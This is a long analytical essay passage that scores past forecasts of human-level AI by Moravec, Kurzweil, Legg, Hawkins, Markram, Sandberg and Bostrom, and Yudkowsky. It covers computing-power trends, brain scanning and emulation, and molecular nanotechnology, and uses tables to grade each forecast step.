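Whether the forecast for home computers came true depends on what counts as an operation. Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, an interview with Kurzweil, includes his chart of computing power per dollar up to 2023. Its last point, for a Google computer, is 130 billion calculations a second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. By that measure, computers reached Moravec's 1998 target about seven years early. But Moravec measured the speed of general-purpose computers running ordinary programs. A processor with sixteen cores at 5 gigahertz, completing four instructions per cycle, does about 320,000 MIPS, or about 1/300 of the target.

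The difference comes from specialised chips. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, objected in the 1998 commentary that Moravec had assumed a cheap machine must be a general-purpose one. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped, and gave the example of the graphics chips that manufacturers were adding to computers, but he thought the advantage "may be fleeting". In 2012, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest using two graphics chips.

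*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) used the same kind of chart, plotting the computing speed that $1,000 had bought in 49 machines over the twentieth century. Speed had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by 2001, so growth was faster than exponential. It had also continued through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 engineers would no longer be able to shrink transistors, and that a sixth technology would take over.

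His causal explanation was that people use each generation of tools to build the next, and put more resources into a technology as it becomes more effective. When one method is exhausted, he argued, another replaces it. This causal model is loose because it gives no way to predict when a replacement will be ready or what would prevent one. The main evidence for it is the curve it is supposed to explain.

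Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil, after a talk in about 2004, why the price of computing would keep falling at its old pace once machines as capable as people were designing chips thousands of times faster than people could. Kurzweil answered that research by AI was what would keep the trend on track. Yudkowsky thought this answer treated the curve as more basic than the human work that had produced it. His criticism is fair, because the past curve is no longer good evidence about the future one if the people and machines doing the research change that much.

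The curve has already failed a simpler test, a price forecast for 2023. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and that $1,000 would buy this in 2023. Kurzweil's own chart shows about 150 times less computing power for that price. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes the shortfall as two orders of magnitude. Nevertheless, *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* adds a 2023 graphics card to the same plot and finds the trend essentially unbroken. Both descriptions are understandable, because a miss of two orders of magnitude is hard to see on a chart that covers sixteen.

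At the recent rate of improvement for AI chips, 1.49-fold a year, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in about 2036. Kurzweil's argument for a singularity in 2045, as AI Impacts reconstructs it, starts from a higher figure, with $1,000 buying about 10¹⁷ operations a second in the early 2030s. At the same rate, that would happen in about 2040. The singularity could still arrive by 2045 if progress speeds up, but hardware is behind the schedule that Kurzweil's argument assumes.

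Vinge's forecast required much less progress in hardware. He said that a leveling off in the early 2000s would be a sign that the forecast was failing. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly in the middle of that decade, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and total computing power kept growing. His premise about hardware held, but whether faster hardware leads to greater-than-human intelligence remains an open question.

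### Legg's forecast

Legg (2009) published his forecast in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* the year before he co-founded DeepMind. For ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he wrote out his probabilities more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the average was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to do 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. A home computer with two good graphics cards could already do about 10¹³ on the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use. This matched Moravec's 1988 estimate for a brain, about twenty years earlier than Moravec had forecast. Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would still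 help, because researchers could use them to search for algorithms and could get by with less efficient ones.

He looked to both neuroscience and machine learning for the algorithms. Neuroscientists had found that the brain does a form of reinforcement learning, and he took this as a hint that AGI could use it too. They understood the cortex much less well, and he doubted they would help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models powerful enough to fill the cortex's role. His candidates included deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network.

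The guess was good, although the methods were wrong. Deep belief networks fell out of use, but the transformer appeared in 2017 and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by 2020. Developers later used reinforcement learning to turn such models into reasoning models and agents. The hardware forecast was slightly optimistic. The Frontier supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, two years later than forecast. No machine is near 10²⁰ on the standard test, though a cluster of 100,000 AI chips can reach it in low-precision arithmetic.

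At the end of 2011 Legg kept the same dates and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption images, chat and control a robot arm, came close in 2022 but did not process sound.

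Carl Shulman, commenting on the 2009 post, questioned the 90% range. He argued that other well-informed people, including the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed with Legg, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates, though he admitted his sample was probably biased. Shulman was right to question whether anyone could justify that range in 2009, even if it proves correct.

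The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg now separates minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories. He put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after that.

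The 2009 post makes no such distinction, so an auditor should judge its forecast by the phrase it used, "roughly human level AGI". The year it considered most likely has passed, and the average of its forecast is two years away. Legg also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it, and people are already arguing over whether current models qualify.

### Whether a brain comparison can give a date

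Most of the early criticism of Moravec concerned the size of his estimate. In the 1998 commentary, Sandberg grouped the cells of the cortex into about 10⁸ columns, with 10¹⁴ links between them. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal counts as one instruction, the total is 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the number of signals measures how hard the brain works but is a poor measure of how much useful computing it does. With the retina, he could compare its results with a computer's, regardless of what went on inside the cells.

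The physicist Włodzisław Duch thought the size of the estimate was a small part of the problem. Japan's Fifth Generation project had concentrated on how many logical steps its computers could perform per second, and little had come of it. Duch argued that AI needed the right structure as well as speed, and that nobody knew how to represent common sense or complex knowledge. Moravec answered that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed, and pointed out that a human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's.

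He was right that scale mattered but wrong about what to scale. In the same commentary he wrote that methods more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior for robots". He argued that the brain had to use huge numbers of slow components, while a fast computer did not. In 1989 he had compared the abilities of neural networks to the simple learning of slugs.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph for the first and nothing for the other two. As knowledge grows, the computing power needed falls, so the available computing power must eventually reach it, but we cannot work out when from a measurement of the brain.

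Yudkowsky compares computing power to electrical power. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in very different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently. He makes the same objection to forecasts based on all the computation done by evolution, which someone had estimated at over 10⁴⁰ operations.

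In the essay, the imaginary Moravec replies that the brain estimate is still some evidence. He argues that evolution found a design for general intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to find one with similar computing power, allowing a margin of perhaps ten or a hundred times. Yudkowsky answers that, by this reasoning, computers should already have been as agile as spiders, and they were not.

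In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec argued that copying the brain neuron by neuron would require enormous computing power but little insight. A more abstract program would need less computing power, and could perhaps run on existing machines, but would be much harder to find. He thus accepted that the computing power required depends on what engineers know. His estimate assumed a level of abstraction between these extremes, and he gave no strong reason why engineers would succeed at that level first.

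Yudkowsky's critics replied that forecasts based on computer power have mostly pointed to the 2020s or 2030s, and that these dates look good compared with those from other methods. They look even better now that AI has nearly matched the range of human intellectual work. But Moravec's forecast shows that an unsound method can produce a good date, because his two errors cancelled each other out.

The electricity comparison is too strong in one respect. AI has improved steadily and measurably with computing power, so anyone who tracked the supply of computing was tracking a real cause of progress. But researchers learned the size of the effect by training networks of different sizes, and they could not have learned it by studying a brain.

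Brain comparisons may be more useful for estimating the computing power needed to run an AI. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, it needs 3.5 × 10¹² operations a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. GPT-3 was well below human level and could not see or move, so a complete mind might need more. Moravec's estimate still seems plausible for running a capable program.

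Estimates of the brain's computing power are still too uncertain to predict when AI will arrive. They range from 3 × 10¹² operations per second, after correcting the size of the retina, to Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶. The gap is about thirteen doublings, which would take more than twenty years at the recent rate for AI chips. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines added the computation needed for training, which earlier forecasts had left out, but that amount is also uncertain.

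### How the steps scored

| Step | Forecaster | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power makes AI more capable | Moravec, Legg | Held | Networks improved predictably with training compute |
| $10 million buys 10¹³ operations a second before 2010 | Moravec | Held | Virginia Tech did it for $6 million by 2004 |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ before 2030 | Moravec | Reached by another route | Specialised chips did it by about 2023 |
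| 10¹⁴ is enough to run human-level AI | Moravec | Not yet testable | No machine has the full range of human abilities |
| AI has to wait for cheap machines | Moravec | Failed | Companies bought enormous computers for it |
| Robots with the skills of a lizard by 2010 | Moravec | Failed | Robots of 2010 could do only narrow jobs |
| Hardware progress continues past the early 2000s | Vinge | Held | Parallel processors kept total power growing |
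| $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2023 | Kurzweil | Failed | It bought about 150 times less |
| The fastest computer does 10¹⁸ by 2020 | Legg | Held, two years late | Frontier passed it in 2022 |
| Machine learning fills the role of the cortex by about 2019 | Legg | Reached by another route | Transformers did much of this, and deep belief networks did not |
| Human-level AGI, on average in 2028 | Legg | Not yet testable | The date is still ahead |

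The most important failure was Moravec's belief that AI had to wait for cheap machines. This belief was why he dated AI's arrival by the $1,000 computer rather than the supercomputer. Measurements of chips or retinas could not have tested it, because it was about what people would pay for.

Someone who took Moravec's advice in 2005 would have built robots with specialised control programs and waited for better processors. Moravec did roughly that himself. His company, Seegrid, was making vehicles that navigated by sight, using a computer that he estimated had about the power of a guppy's brain. Someone who read Legg's post in 2010 would have worked on large neural networks and reinforcement learning, running on graphics cards. That was much better advice, but Legg was writing eleven years after Moravec, when researchers had already reported that graphics cards could speed up the training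 of deep networks about a hundredfold.

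## Forecasts that required understanding or copying the brain

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. Many forecasters expected to get that program from the brain, but in different ways. Kurzweil and Hawkins expected brain science to reveal algorithms that engineers could use in machines of any kind. Markram expected a sufficiently detailed simulation of brain tissue to produce a mind. Hanson, and later Sandberg and Bostrom, argued that someone could scan a particular brain and run it as software without knowing how it produces thought.

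| | Learn the algorithms | Simulate a typical brain | Copy a particular brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Kurzweil, Hawkins | Markram | Hanson, Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Scanning | Enough to work out what each region does | Samples of tissue, with rules to fill the gaps | Every connection in one brain |
| Models of neurons | Simplified | Very detailed | As detailed as proves necessary |
| Computing power | Lowest | Very high | High to very high |
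| Validation | The machine does what people do | Simulated tissue behaves like real tissue | The copy keeps the original's memories and skills |

### Kurzweil and Hawkins on the brain's algorithms

Kurzweil's case for reverse-engineering the brain begins with how little information its initial design contains. In the 2001 essay, he estimated that fully describing one adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, while the part of the genome that sets out its initial design takes only about 100 million. Each region repeats the same patterns many times, so engineers could learn how it works without copying every connection. His main example was engineer Lloyd Watts's model of the human auditory system, which located and identified sounds in real time.

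The sequence ran from better imaging to models of single brain regions, then to models of all of them. Researchers could already slice and scan a frozen brain, though too slowly. By 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every connection from close up. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) added dates for the software. He wrote that researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions and would understand all of them in detail within two decades. He expected effective software models of human intelligence to follow by the mid-2020s, and a machine to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

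If robots that scan the brain from inside arrive close to 2030, their scans would come too late to shape software due in the mid-2020s. The 2029 date therefore depends on ordinary imaging improving very fast. Kurzweil wrote that the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year, which would mean a gain of about 130,000-fold over 17 years.

The actual gain was far smaller. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the data rate of neural recordings, which reflects both the number of neurons and how often each is sampled, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, or one doubling every two and a half years. This measure differs slightly from Kurzweil's, but not by enough to explain the gap. The report also says that working out what a circuit does from its structure is still an unsolved problem, so nobody has the detailed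 understanding of every brain region that Kurzweil expected by 2025.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay describes the brain as hundreds of specialised regions, which researchers would decode one at a time. By 2013 he was telling Fortune that the whole neocortex runs one algorithm, on about 300 million pattern recognisers of roughly 100 neurons each (O'Keefe, 2013, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*). He kept the date of 2029 even though he had replaced the mechanism, so the forecast probably depends less on the mechanism than it seems to.

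Hawkins had held a similar view of the neocortex since 2004. In his memory-prediction framework, the cortex stores sequences of patterns and constantly uses them to predict what comes next. According to CIO Insight's *Emerging Tech*, he believed this was the missing link in creating truly intelligent machines. He founded Numenta in 2005 to build them. In about 2014 he told a conference that the company would finish building them "in less than five years", as Gospel Herald's *Palm Computing and Numenta Founder Jeff Hawkins Says True Machine Intelligence* reported.

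Numenta did not do so, and no leading AI system uses its learning method. The company later used one observation about the cortex, that only a few of its neurons are active at any moment, to make ordinary neural networks run faster. Hawkins was right that prediction is a powerful way to learn, since language models learn by predicting the next word. But Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had studied next-letter prediction around 1950, and the engineers who built language models worked in that tradition.

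### Markram's simulated brain

By July 2009, when Markram made his ten-year forecast, the Blue Brain project had modelled a 10,000-neuron column of rat cortex. The target was 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, as Scientific American later reported. Markram promised to send a hologram to speak at the conference if the project succeeded, according to The NESS (2009), a sceptics' society.

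Going from 10,000 neurons to 86 billion in ten years would take 23 doublings, or one every five months. Markram's method also modelled the ion channels and voltages in each part of a neuron. A year earlier, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) had estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation* that no supercomputer could run a whole human brain at that level of detail before 2033.

In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which Markram led, for a grant that Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* put at €1 billion. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists protested in an open letter that the plan was too narrow, and the project changed its leadership and shifted its focus to shared data and computing tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had involved about 500 scientists and some €600 million, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.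 Blue Brain's best-known result, published in 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat cortex.

The predicted date was wrong, but nobody has properly tested the claim that a detailed enough brain simulation will produce a mind. Blue Brain's researchers measured a sample of neurons and used rules to place most of the connections. Other groups have since run networks close to the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe these as feasibility tests with simplified biology. Nobody has a wiring diagram of the human brain to use in these networks. If such a network does nothing intelligent, the reason could be the missing wiring rather than a flaw in Markram's idea.

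### Copying a brain without understanding it

In a 1994 essay, Hanson compared uploading to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer who cannot follow the old code can write a program that imitates the old machine, and the code will then run unchanged. Someone copying a brain would likewise need to know how each type of cell responds to its inputs, but not how billions of cells together produce a thought.

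Sandberg and Bostrom turned this into a research plan after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, which Hanson attended. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. They write that emulation requires the ability to scan a brain, turn the images into a model, and run the model. They also require validation, and suggest training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

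The plan depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A program can imitate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents, because small differences in current do not change the bits. In a turbulent fluid, the smallest movements can affect the largest, so no such shortcut exists. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence. They list eleven possible levels of detail, from abstract modules at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. The table gives four of these levels, with their estimates of when the hardware to emulate a human brain would be ready.

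| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Supercomputer | Ordinary computers, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The roadmap labels both sets of dates as applying to $1 million of hardware, but that label seems to be wrong for the supercomputer dates. Those dates match a projection that starts from the fastest machine of 2008, which did about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost about $100 million, and assumes tenfold improvement every 3.7 years. Three tenfold improvements take about 11 years, which leads to 2019. For $1 million, the roadmap's formula gives about 2026 for level 4 and 2041 for level 5.

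Most experts at the workshop thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough, and that the scan would need to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, which means about 10²¹ image points for a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to them a 50% probability of emulation by 2064. An auditor should score the conditional forecast, since it is in the conclusion of the roadmap's own chapter on computing.

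### Emulation research by 2026

A wiring diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which. Researchers make one by slicing a preserved brain into very thin sections, imaging them with an electron microscope, and tracing each neuron from one image to the next. The neuron counts below are approximate, except the worm's.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped at the level of synapses by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
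| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system, in about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | A whole female brain, and a male brain with its nerve cord |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | The whole brain imaged, with tracing under way |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked |

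The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping has fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm, finished in 1986, to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Most of the cost used to come from people checking the computer's tracing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human checking. Better AI has since brought the cost of checking down to about that of imaging.

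The worm is the strongest evidence against the idea that a scan is nearly enough to emulate a brain. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years, yet nobody has a validated emulation of the worm. An electron microscope shows where neurons meet but reveals little about the strength of a connection or the chemicals involved. Recording the neurons' activity would help, but no one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and the figure for the worm is about half. Sandberg and Bostrom knew in 2008 that electrical measurements of the worm were missing, but they still saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate.

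Learning is even harder to simulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay written with an AI model's help, reports that the most advanced worm simulation, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement but cannot learn because its connection strengths are fixed. To model learning, researchers would need to watch synapses change over hours or days, but the microscopes that show enough detail destroy the tissue. The essay argues that a copy with slightly wrong learning rules would resemble the original person at first and then gradually diverge, much as taking a drug for a long time can alter someone's moods and memory.

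Results for the fly are more encouraging. Models built from its wiring diagram cover the whole brain and have correctly predicted how particular neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. Researchers built these models with simplified neurons and little knowledge of the brain's chemistry, so the correct predictions are some evidence for scale separation, at least for simple behaviour.

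Computing power has turned out to be less of an obstacle than Sandberg and Bostrom expected. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, three years after the date they gave, and estimates of how much is needed have fallen. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the longer report, puts a human-scale simulation at about 10¹⁹ operations a second, a thousandth of the roadmap's figure for level 5. Memory and moving data between chips are now the harder hardware problems, and the lack of measurements to put into the models is a bigger problem than either.

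Few people have worked on emulation, so slow progress does not show that it is impossibly hard. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to it. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, which would barely fit the roadmap's "before mid-century".

### What deep learning took from neuroscience

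The claim that brain science would supply the algorithms is the hardest step to score, because leading AI systems are neural networks and some of their main ideas came from studying brains. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons in 1943. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge in one place and at one angle. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this pattern in 1980, and it led to convolution, in which a network applies the same small detector across a whole image. AlexNet was a convolutional network. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of experiments on how animals learn from rewards.

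All of these ideas existed before 1990. Kurzweil and Hawkins were forecasting what later brain research would add, and it is hard to find anything essential that it added. The transformer came from work on machine translation and does not copy any known brain circuit. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything like backpropagation. The scaling laws came from training networks of different sizes.

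Neuroscience seems to have been an important early cause of deep learning but a minor cause of its progress after 2010. AlexNet and GPT-3 would probably have appeared at about the same time even if nobody had improved a brain scanner after 1990. Had nobody ever studied neurons, engineers might still have reached layered networks through statistics, but perhaps decades later.

Since then, much of the influence has gone from AI to neuroscience. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had already developed a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the difference between expected and actual reward when, in 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal the same kind of difference. AI also made the fly's wiring diagram affordable by doing much of the tracing.

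Some researchers argue that language models have come to resemble the brain's language areas. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. The best models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some of the recordings, and models that were better at guessing the next word also matched the brain better. But Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed such data in 2024 and found that simple features, such as sentence length and word position, accounted for much of the match.

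Even a close resemblance would not show that brain science caused the success. Two systems that learn to predict language may arrive at similar solutions separately. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up patterns that human brains produced. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model trained on someone's diary that could imitate the writer's style and opinions but, if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, would probably invent one. By their definition the model is a simulation, because it copies what the brain produced and not how the brain works. Language models do the same with the writing of millions of people.

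Kurzweil had described this route too. In his 2001 essay he listed several ways to get the software, and called reverse-engineering the brain the "most compelling". Another was to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He expected computers to be able to read on their own in the 2010s, and people could then have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. This is a good description of what happened, and the date is close. But he gave it only one paragraph, followed by a much longer account of brain scanning.

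It is fairer to read Kurzweil's brain step narrowly, as a claim about new discoveries from better scanning, because that is the version he dated. On that reading, engineers reached the goal by another route. If any debt to neuroscience counts, the step held and his causal model looks largely correct, but he then gets credit for work done before he made the forecast. He does deserve credit for judging that networks loosely modelled on neurons could learn human skills, since many AI researchers had given up on such networks by 2001.

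### One route among several

Forecasters often give good reasons to think that one route to human-level AI is sufficient, and readers then treat it as necessary. If Rᵢ is the date at which route i is complete, human-level AI arrives at

T = min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ).

Slow progress in brain scanning delays only the routes that need scanning, so it does not delay T if another route is faster. Anyone who relied on Ana's forecast in the example of the two forecasters in 1999 would have mistakenly expected slow scanning to delay T.

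The mistake can be large even when no single route looks promising. Suppose three independent routes have chances of 10%, 15% and 20% of succeeding by a certain date. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 39%. Real routes share causes such as cheap computers, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the true figure would be lower than 39% but still higher than 20%.

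Sandberg and Bostrom avoided the mistake of treating understanding or copying the brain as necessary for AI by naming AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. Kurzweil avoided it in principle, though his paragraph about reading is easy to miss. Hawkins made the mistake by treating a theory of the cortex as what AI was missing. His claim is the easiest of the three to refute, because machines have come close to the full range of human intellectual work without such a theory. This does not show that reverse-engineering the brain would have failed, and it might have worked given another thirty years.

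| Step | Forecaster | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks loosely modelled on neurons can learn human skills | Kurzweil | Held | Nearly every leading AI system is one |
| Brain scanning improves twofold every year | Kurzweil | Failed | Recording improved about a hundredfold in 17 years |
| Researchers understand every brain region by 2025 | Kurzweil | Failed | They cannot yet infer function from structure |
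| Software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s | Kurzweil | Reached by another route | Networks learned from human text |
| Computers read for themselves in the 2010s | Kurzweil | Held | Language models did well on reading tests by 2018 |
| Intelligent machines need a theory of the neocortex | Hawkins | Failed | Engineers did without one |
| A simulated human brain by 2019 | Markram | Failed | The largest projects did not come close |
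| Enough detail produces a mind | Markram | Not yet testable | No one has the wiring of a whole mammal's brain |
| A supercomputer fast enough for level 4 by 2019 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Held, three years late | Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022 |
| Computing power is a main obstacle to emulation | Sandberg and Bostrom | Failed | Missing measurements hold the models back more |
| Funding for scanning is a main obstacle | Sandberg and Bostrom | Held | Even a mouse brain could cost billions of dollars |
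| Human emulation before mid-century, if level 5 is enough | Sandberg and Bostrom | Not yet testable | The date is still ahead |
| Copied brains come before designed AI | Hanson | Not yet testable | Neither has fully arrived, but AI is far ahead |

Hanson's order of events will very probably turn out to be wrong, so the starting condition for his scenario would not be met. His economic argument may still apply. He expected wages to fall because copying a worker would cost little more than the hardware to run the copy, so employers could keep adding workers until pay dropped to about that cost. The argument requires workers that are cheap to copy and can replace people, but they don't have to be copied from brains. A company that has trained one AI model can already run thousands of copies of it.

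## Forecasts that relied on molecular nanotechnology

Kurzweil wanted to scan the brain with robots the size of blood cells, and he expected molecular nanotechnology to supply them. Drexler expected nanotechnology to produce computers vastly faster than silicon ones. Yudkowsky feared that people would use it to destroy the world, so he treated its arrival as the deadline for building AI.

### Drexler's proposal

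In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a machine called an assembler, which would hold reactive molecules and join them at chosen points. Chemists usually mix molecules in a solution and let them collide, but an assembler would push them together and use physical force to supply any energy the reaction needed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, calls this process mechanosynthesis. *Looking Forward*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, compares molecular manufacturing to an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms.

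Drexler's main evidence came from living cells, where molecular machines called ribosomes already build proteins from genetic instructions. He thought engineers could start by designing new proteins and use them to make tougher tools, which would eventually make assemblers. Assemblers could copy themselves, so a few could become trillions. They could also build brain-like circuits that ran a million times faster than neurons.

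In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler calculated that a computer made of tiny sliding rods could perform 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt, though nobody knew how to make one. At that efficiency, matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴ instructions a second, would take a hundredth of a watt. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, which is roughly 7,000 times less per watt than Drexler's figure.

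### Kurzweil's robots in the capillaries

Kurzweil expected engineers to replace flat silicon chips with three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes. He estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a brain. He also listed several alternatives, including three-dimensional silicon chips, so his hardware forecast did not depend on nanotubes.

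In *The Story of the 21st Century* (Zacks, 2000), Kurzweil said he first proposed the robots in response to the objection that scanners could not see enough detail inside a living brain. He replied that a scanning tip could if it was right next to a neuron, so billions of robots should carry tips through every capillary and share their findings over a wireless network. He said all of this was already possible "except for the size and the cost". He expected cheaper computing to bring the cost down enough within 25 to 30 years. He also said that engineers were shrinking technology by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, which would make the robots small enough within 30 years.

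In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) gave the date as 2029 and predicted more uses for the robots. They would sit beside the nerves from the sense organs to create virtual reality, and would extend people's memory and thinking.

The rate of miniaturisation Kurzweil gave is too slow to produce robots the size of blood cells by 2030. Shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade makes a machine about 176 times shorter in three decades. A red blood cell is about 8 micrometres wide, so the machine would have had to be 1.4 millimetres long in 2000, with its scanner, computer, radio and motor already working. In 2001 Sandia National Laboratories announced a robot about 16 millimetres across, which it thought might be the smallest self-contained robot yet. At Kurzweil's rate, a robot of that size would shrink to the size of a blood cell in about 2045. He expected the rate to increase,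 but did not calculate how that would affect the robots.

The predicted rate of shrinkage was a good guess. In December 2025 researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan reported swimming robots about 0.3 millimetres long, each with its own computer and temperature sensor. Shrinking from 16 millimetres to 0.3 in 25 years works out to about fivefold a decade. Two robots are weak evidence for a trend, though, and the new ones are still nearly forty times too long. They also run on light, which would be hard to supply deep inside a brain.

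### Yudkowsky's deadline

In March 1999, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians mailing list that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. Four months later, he listed dates for each technology at "CRNS", short for "current rate, no Singularity". He explained in *The Plan to Singularity* that each date assumed that progress continued at its present pace and that none of the other technologies had arrived, so his date for AI assumed no nanocomputers.

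| Written | Nanotechnology | AI | Uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | War fought with it before 2015, at the earliest 2003 | 2020, at the earliest 2006 | Not given |
| July 1999 | 2015 | 2020 | 2040 |
| 2000 | Even odds by 2012, then moved to 2010 or earlier | 2020 | 2040 |

Yudkowsky expected governments and other organisations to race for nanotechnological weapons, which he thought lacked the features that had kept nuclear weapons from being used. He believed AI would arrive about ten years too late at the current rate. But he thought money and talent could speed up AI research fairly easily, so his target of 2010 or earlier was plausible. He considered uploading too far behind to catch up.

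In case nanotechnology came first anyway, he proposed designing a seed AI in advance to run on nanocomputers, whose speed would make up for the AI's lack of intelligence. He also suggested survival stations in space.

Yudkowsky's plan gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. If he divided the remaining 5% evenly between earlier and later dates, he left only 2.5% for dates after 2020, and nanotechnology had not arrived by then. He was probably overconfident, though he could have been unlucky. His evidence was that IBM had spelled its name in xenon atoms, that scientists had formed chemical bonds mechanically, and that investment was growing. An assembler would have to do far more than move a few atoms, and he admitted that he could not find an explanation of the stages nanotechnology would go through, so he had no list of steps to support his precise range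 of dates.

Other members of the list challenged the argument. One, who signed himself den Otter, pointed out that Yudkowsky's dates left five years between nanotechnology and AI, which was plenty of time for a disaster. He also argued that people might escape nanotechnology by moving into space, but could not escape a superhuman AI. Billy Brown thought humanity had a very good chance without early AI. Yudkowsky thought it was a "fifty-fifty coinflip" whether superhuman machines would treat people well. He wanted to hurry because he thought every other happy outcome was much less likely.

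### Garfinkel's review and the replies

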